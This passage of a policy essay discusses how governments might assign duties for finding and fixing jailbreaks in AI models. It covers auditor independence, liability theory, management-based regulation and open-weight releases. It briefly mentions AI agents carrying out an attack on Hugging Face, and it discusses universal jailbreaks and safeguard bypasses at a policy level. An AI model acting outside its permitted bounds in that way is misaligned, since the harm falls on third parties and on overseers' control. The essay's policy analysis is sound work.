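An auditor with few clients can't afford to lose one. If the eight developers in the example were split equally among four verifiers, each verifier would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. California's rule that fees may not depend on the result doesn't help much, because a dissatisfied company can pay the full fee and hire another auditor the next year. A ban on financial interests, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act's rules for annual audits, doesn't help much either, because the bill has to allow the audit fee.

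Auditors may also hope to work for the company. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The signed law only bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during its audit, and more generally from having interests that would impair their judgment. The 12-month bans would have been safer, but they would have excluded some of the most qualified people, many of whom have recently worked at a developer. A reasonable compromise might be to let former employees audit any company except their last employer.

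The draft Great American AI Act would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls a liability shield. Without it, a small non-profit would probably refuse to assess a model that might contribute to a billion-dollar attack. But the shield also removes one of the main reasons for a private auditor to be careful, so most of the incentive would have to come from the threat of losing its licence. That threat could be weak, because CAISI will hesitate to close a verifier if there are only four.

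Having the government choose the verifier would deal more directly with verifiers' dependence on the developers they check. Developers could pay into a common fund, and CAISI could assign each of them a verifier for a fixed term of perhaps three years, so a developer couldn't replace a strict verifier with a lenient one. The draft already lets CAISI collect fees from verifiers and large developers, so this would be a fairly small change. But it would also give CAISI some influence over which verifiers stay in business, and a White House that disliked a developer could have the harshest verifier assigned to it. Assigning verifiers at random would reduce that risk.

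CAISI should also check the verifiers' work by attacking a few of the models they have assessed. If a verifier reported that a model had strong safeguards, and a month later CAISI's testers broke them within an hour using a method that was already public, CAISI would have good reason to re-examine that verifier's other clients.

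## Whether developers should carry the responsibility

An auditor can hold a developer only to duties that the developer already has. The case for making developers test for, report and repair jailbreaks is strong when they run the model on their own servers. The case for making them pay for every harm is weaker, because nobody can remove every jailbreak. Most of the argument no longer applies once a developer has published a model's parameters.

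### The argument and how well it holds up

The argument for a developer's duty has four premises:

- The state can't test every model.
- The developer knows its model best and can repair it fastest.
- The developer profits from a risk that falls largely on other people.
- The state can enforce a duty without repeating the developer's tests.

The earlier staffing example, in which 30 models needed 80 testers, is good evidence that no agency can test every version in use. But the government could charge developers a fee and hire outsiders to do the testing, so the staffing shortage alone doesn't show that developers should do it themselves. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had finished a very large search. Since a small public team can find what a developer misses, a duty on developers should add to public testing, not replace it.

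The easiest part of the argument to accept is that developers can repair flaws quickly. Nobody else can retrain the classifiers on a hosted model, and OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. It is less certain that developers know more than outsiders. They have logs and test records that outsiders never see, but Amazon found the bypass in Fable 5, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic, describing its work with CAISI and UK AISI, says specialist teams can help uncover complex, subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge to spot.

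The profits are large. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's private-market valuation at roughly $1 trillion in July. A hospital attacked with one of the company's models might never have been a customer. Developers do lose money when a jailbreak causes a scandal, as Anthropic did when it had to withdraw Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, but the government caused that loss, over a bypass with no known victims. After a real attack (finding C), the victim may never learn which model the attacker used, so customers can't punish the developer.

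There is much less evidence that the state can enforce a duty without repeating the tests. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. Inspectors could rerun a sample of recorded attacks with little effort, but they also have to notice what a developer left out of its records, which takes some of the same skill as finding jailbreaks. The FAA struggled to notice such omissions at Boeing.

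The same premises also give reasons not to rely on developers alone. An agency that is too small to test models may also be too small to check the developers' tests. A company that knows the most about a flaw and earns money from the model has both the ability and a reason to keep quiet about it. The argument therefore supports putting a duty on developers only if a public body can check their results.

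### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Tort law, which decides who pays for accidents, offers one way to choose who should have the duty. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important on tort theory in fifty years and credits it with much of the field's vocabulary, including "cheapest cost avoider".

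*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that, on efficiency grounds, the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. If it is uncertain whether an activity is worth its cost to society, the party best placed to weigh the benefits against the costs should pay. For accidents and pollution, that suggests whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily get that party to act, for example by paying it.

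Suppose one kind of attack would cause $10 million of harm a year. The developer could prevent it for $1 million, and the potential victims could protect themselves for $6 million. Society does best if the developer spends the $1 million, and making the developer responsible for the $10 million of harm gives it a reason to do so.

Attackers could avoid the harm simply by not attacking, but they are often abroad or anonymous, so the law has to place a duty on someone else as well. Who that is depends on the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers used Fable 5 partly on code whose vulnerabilities were already public. An organisation running such code can usually protect itself by installing an update, which may be less of a burden than a classifier that interrupts thousands of programmers. But potential victims can do almost nothing to protect themselves from a universal jailbreak that gives real help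 with a pathogen. The principle therefore supports a heavy duty on developers for the most dangerous jailbreaks and a light one for something like finding A, the outsider's narrow jailbreak with no known harm.

Developers already weigh false alarms against harm from misuse when they decide how wide to make a classifier's safety margin. But false alarms lose them customers, while much of the harm from misuse falls on third parties, so they have a reason to make the margin too narrow. Developers don't always follow this incentive, since Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 unusually wide at launch. A company with less to lose from a scandal may be more likely to follow it.

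Calabresi and Melamed also compare two ways of reducing accidents. The law can make people pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much of an activity to do, or society can set the limits itself, for example by banning cars above a certain horsepower. The main drawback of setting limits is that officials have to know an activity's benefits as well as its costs, and learning both is very expensive for a central authority. For example, the June export controls barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair critical software.

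Making developers pay for harm caused by jailbreaks has its own problems. The victim has to prove which model the attacker used, and the developer has to be able to afford the damages. Even a very rich company might be unable to pay for the damage from a pandemic. So the principle is a fairly good guide to who should act, but liability alone is unlikely to make them do it.

### Regulating how a firm manages its risks

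A regulator can instead tell the company how to look for danger. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides rules into three types by the stage of a firm's work they target. Technology-based rules specify the equipment or methods a firm must use. Performance-based rules specify the result. Management-based rules require the firm to plan by identifying its own hazards, deciding how to control them, checking that the controls work and correcting them when they don't.

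For jailbreaks, a technology-based rule might require a particular type of classifier, and would probably be out of date within months. A performance-based rule might require that no expert can break a model's safeguards in under 100 hours. This second kind of rule is closer to how governments regulate cars. ABC News points out that the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Jailbreak tests would be less consistent than crash tests, because the time an expert needs to break a model depends on the expert, their access and their luck.

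Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules make most sense when the government can't easily measure results and firms differ from one another or keep changing their technology. Jailbreaks meet both conditions. The best-known management-based rules are for food safety. American meat and fish processors have to find the points in production where they can control contamination, set a limit at each point, monitor it, and record what they do when something exceeds the limit. A developer could do much the same with its trained refusals, classifiers and account monitoring. California's SB 53 is already largely a management-based rule, because it makes developers write and follow their own safety frameworks.

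Coglianese and Lazer also show why a duty to fix problems can discourage a company from looking for them. In their example, a firm has a 10% chance of finding an improvement that saves it $1 million. The search is worth $100,000 on average (0.1 × $1 million), so the firm will search if doing so costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of finding something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it. The search then loses the firm $100,000 on average ($100,000 − 0.1 × $2 million), so the firm prefers not to look.

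The same could happen to a developer that has to repair every serious jailbreak it finds but doesn't have to search for any. If the search costs $50,000, the firm in the example loses $150,000 on average by searching. Searching is worthwhile only if the expected penalty for not searching is higher than that. If the regulator would notice only one missed search in ten, the fine has to exceed $1.5 million. These sums are invented, and a real developer's would be much larger, but even this fine is above California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The penalty for not searching therefore has to be high, or inspections have to be frequent.

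The food rules have a mixed record at best. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year and usually looked at one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors didn't have a plan that complied. The Agriculture Department had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could tell only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review all the plans.

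Firms also know that inspectors will probably miss some hazards, so they have little reason to record the ones that would be expensive to fix. This is the most worrying problem for finding B, the unused universal jailbreak that only the developer's testers know about.

Regulators should find AI developers easier to supervise than food companies in two respects. There are perhaps ten or twenty frontier developers, whereas the American rules on chemical accidents that Coglianese and Lazer also examine covered more than 25,000 sites. Inspectors can also attack a hosted model at any time, without telling the developer or waiting for a production line to start. But a red-teaming plan is probably harder to judge than a plan for processing fish.

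The meat rules combined planning with laboratory tests for salmonella and *E. coli*. A law on jailbreaks could similarly require developers to plan their own searches, while inspectors test models with a changing set of known jailbreaks. A model that failed would clearly have a problem, though passing would prove little. This seems better than relying on plans alone. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that management-based strategies can help, but are unlikely to produce results reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

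### Objections to the duty

**Developers would be judging themselves.** The developer designs the tests, runs them and decides which results are serious. It also decides what the safeguards are supposed to block. Anthropic, for instance, says it may add or remove items on its list of prohibited cyber uses. That's reasonable for a company's own policy, but if a legal duty were based on that policy, the company could reduce the number of jailbreaks it has to report by permitting more uses.

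The best reply is to separate searching for jailbreaks from judging them. A law could define the dangerous outcomes, leave the developer to search for ways of reaching them, and let CAISI decide disputed cases. Judging a known jailbreak takes far less work than finding one. An outside auditor would help too, although Coglianese and Lazer warn that the regulator must then determine whether the firm complied and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed.

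**The duty would burden small developers.** Suppose a developer releases four versions a year, each needing 1,000 hours of expert testing at $150 an hour. Testing would cost $600,000 a year, which is 0.12% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 12% for one that takes in $5 million. A rule that applied to both would help the large company get rid of a competitor.

This is a good reason for thresholds, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company with a very capable model could cause as much harm as a large one. It would be better to base the duty to test on what the model can do, and to use the company's size to decide who pays. The government could give small firms free access to a standard set of tests, or help pay for expert testing for the few that build dangerous models. Coglianese and Lazer note that subsidies can get firms to plan as well as penalties can.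 A start-up that builds an app on a large developer's hosted model could mostly rely on that developer's safeguards, and would need to test only what it changed.

Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and UK AISI's results give no reason to doubt this. It therefore seems unfair to punish a company just because its model can be jailbroken.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Negligence is the obvious answer to the objection, but Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* describes a weakness in it. Someone who takes due care never pays for accidents, so they will keep increasing a risky activity until doing more no longer benefits them. It would be better for society if they stopped earlier, when the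 benefit of doing a little more no longer exceeds the harm from the extra accidents. A developer with good classifiers could, for example, offer a dangerous model to 100 million people instead of 10,000 vetted ones without taking the additional risk into account.

Strict liability would make developers account for the harm that jailbreaks cause. But it would probably fall most heavily on developers that host their models and keep logs, because plaintiffs could use those logs to prove a connection to an attack. A developer whose model ran on the attacker's own computer would be much harder to sue, even if its model was easier to misuse. Developers might also respond by keeping fewer logs.

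A statutory duty can avoid much of this problem by penalising how a company handles jailbreaks. A developer would break the law if it failed to search for them properly, hid what it found or took too long to fix it, but not merely because somebody found a new jailbreak. The rule would still need to limit how widely a company may release a model whose safeguards experts can break in a few hours, because careful testing doesn't make such a model safe for everyone.

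**Developers can't test for some dangers because only the state knows about them.** The NSA, for example, may know that a foreign intelligence service is looking for a particular kind of flaw, or that an answer that looks harmless would help somebody attack a classified system.

This limits what the developer can be held responsible for, but it also suggests that the government has a duty. In June Anthropic had to work out for itself what to repair, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't guarantee developers any more information. If officials want a developer to fix a classified problem, they should have to tell at least a few of its security-cleared staff what the problem is. Officials may sometimes have a good reason to say nothing, perhaps because explaining would expose a spy. They could still restrict the model if they had the legal power, but it would be wrong to penalise the developer for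 not fixing the problem.

### Where the parties stand

The main American parties agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Hardly anyone claims that the government can test everything. The parties disagree mostly about whether developers should be required to do their part.

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the industry's rules "should be codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. In the same post, it promised to work towards a "voluntary" industry standard. The two are compatible if the law follows the standard, but the post gives no date for the change. Anthropic had a particular interest in clear rules about when the government may act, because it had just lost its best products for weeks over a bypass it considered trivial.

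In June, OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI, the government's AI testing body, more resources and responsibilities, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article in Hindustan Times. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI has also said it wants Congress to require outside assessments under uniform rules. It seems less willing to pay for harm, since it briefly supported a bill limiting developers' liability.

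The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. ABC News reports that in September the president asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". He has since commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. But in June his administration had used export controls against Anthropic. Developers therefore have few written duties but can still face a severe penalty, which makes it hard for them to decide how much testing is enough.

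According to the same *Wall Street Journal* article, David Sacks and other White House advisers have warned that an overzealous testing process, whoever runs it, could slow releases and hinder innovation. The concern is serious because every week of delay also keeps a useful model from defenders. But Sacks also defended the action against Fable 5. A routine duty to test, with published rules on what happens after a finding, would probably delay fewer products than occasional emergency bans.

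Leading members of Congress want more from both government and developers. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require outside checks of the largest developers. Obernolte also wants a much larger CAISI, and told the House hearing in July that the attack on Hugging Face "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported his withdrawn amendment to give the centre $100 million. The parties agree more on funding for testing than on penalties for developers.

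Civil society groups mostly criticise the lack of independent checks on the companies. The Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts and publicly funded assessors, while Fathom accepts private verifiers but wants the government to be able to order early repairs. The groups object mainly to the public having to take developers' test results on trust, rather than to developers testing their own models, which any scheme would need.

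Meta has been more sceptical of binding rules. When it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta did sign the White House accord a year later. Its complaint about uncertainty is partly valid for open-weight models, because a duty written for hosted models could require developers to do things they cannot do.

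### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't watch how people use the copies, close an attacker's account or withdraw the model. Of the four premises, only the claim that the state can't test everything is as strong as before. The developer may still know the model best, but it can repair only future versions. It may also earn little from the model directly, while other companies charge customers to use it. And if a regulator orders a repair, the copies already on attackers' computers won't change.

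Calabresi and Melamed's principle therefore has different implications before and after publication. The developer's duty should be heaviest beforehand, because it can then avoid the harm more easily than anyone else, by not publishing. Since users can remove the trained refusals, the developer learns more here from testing the model's capabilities than from testing its safeguards. The developer should test the model without the refusals, and also after further training for a harmful purpose.

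If the model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, better refusals wouldn't solve the problem. The developer could try to leave the dangerous material out of the training data, though attackers might be able to teach the model some of it afterward. It could also offer the model on its own servers for a few months, watch how people misuse it, and only then decide whether to publish the parameters. The delay would disadvantage researchers and businesses, including hospitals or banks that want to run a model without sending their data to anyone.

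After publication, other parties can do more than the developer.

| Who | What the law could require | What this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test without safeguards before publishing, then warn hosts about serious findings | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Companies that host the model for customers | Run classifiers, act against suspicious accounts, report attacks | People who run the model on their own machines |
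| Businesses that build products on it | Keep the safeguards on and install new versions | Attackers who use the model directly |
| Users | Face prosecution for using the model in an attack | Attackers whom the police can't identify or reach |

Hosts are the most promising of these. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model can see the requests and put its own classifier in front of the model, much as a closed developer does. It may not know the model as well as the developer, so the developer should have to publish a suitable classifier and tell hosts about new jailbreaks. The developer could also require safeguards in its licence. Honest hosts would probably comply, and the law could deal with some of the others. But a rule that applied only to hosts might push the most determined attackers to run models on their own hardware, where nobody would see their requests.

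It is also hard to say when a model is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic's draft scale measures a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools attackers already have, and a regulator could judge an open-weight release the same way. But the first developer to publish a dangerous capability would then carry the whole burden, because the next could argue that its model added nothing new. A company that expected a competitor to publish soon would have little reason to wait. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a fixed limit for the worst dangers, such as help with pathogens, and comparing models with existing tools only for less serious ones.

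Foreign developers make such limits much harder to enforce. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek have shown that Chinese open-weight models can be capable and easy to misuse. If an American company held back a model while a similar Chinese one was free to download, this would barely hinder attackers, and American developers would lose customers. A strict American limit therefore makes most sense for capabilities that no published model has yet.

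A government still has some influence over a foreign developer that wants customers in its country. The EU's AI Act applies to companies outside Europe that sell their models there, and open-weight models with systemic risk aren't exempt from its safety duties. The Commission could order such a company to stop distributing a model in Europe, but it couldn't recover copies already downloaded. American lawmakers could require US hosting companies to apply the same safeguards to every model of a given capability, wherever it was developed. Federal agencies could refuse to buy products built on models that fail a safeguard test. CAISI can keep testing foreign open-weight models without permission and tell businesses which ones are easy to hijack.

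None of this would affect a group that downloads a model in a country with no such rules. Restricting that group's access would take an agreement between governments, above all the United States and China, on which capabilities nobody should publish. Anthropic hopes its work with the US government could be the beginning of a template for global coordination. So far that work concerns closed models, which their developers can still change after release. For open-weight models, any agreement would have to apply before publication, so each government would need a way to find out what its own developers were about to release.
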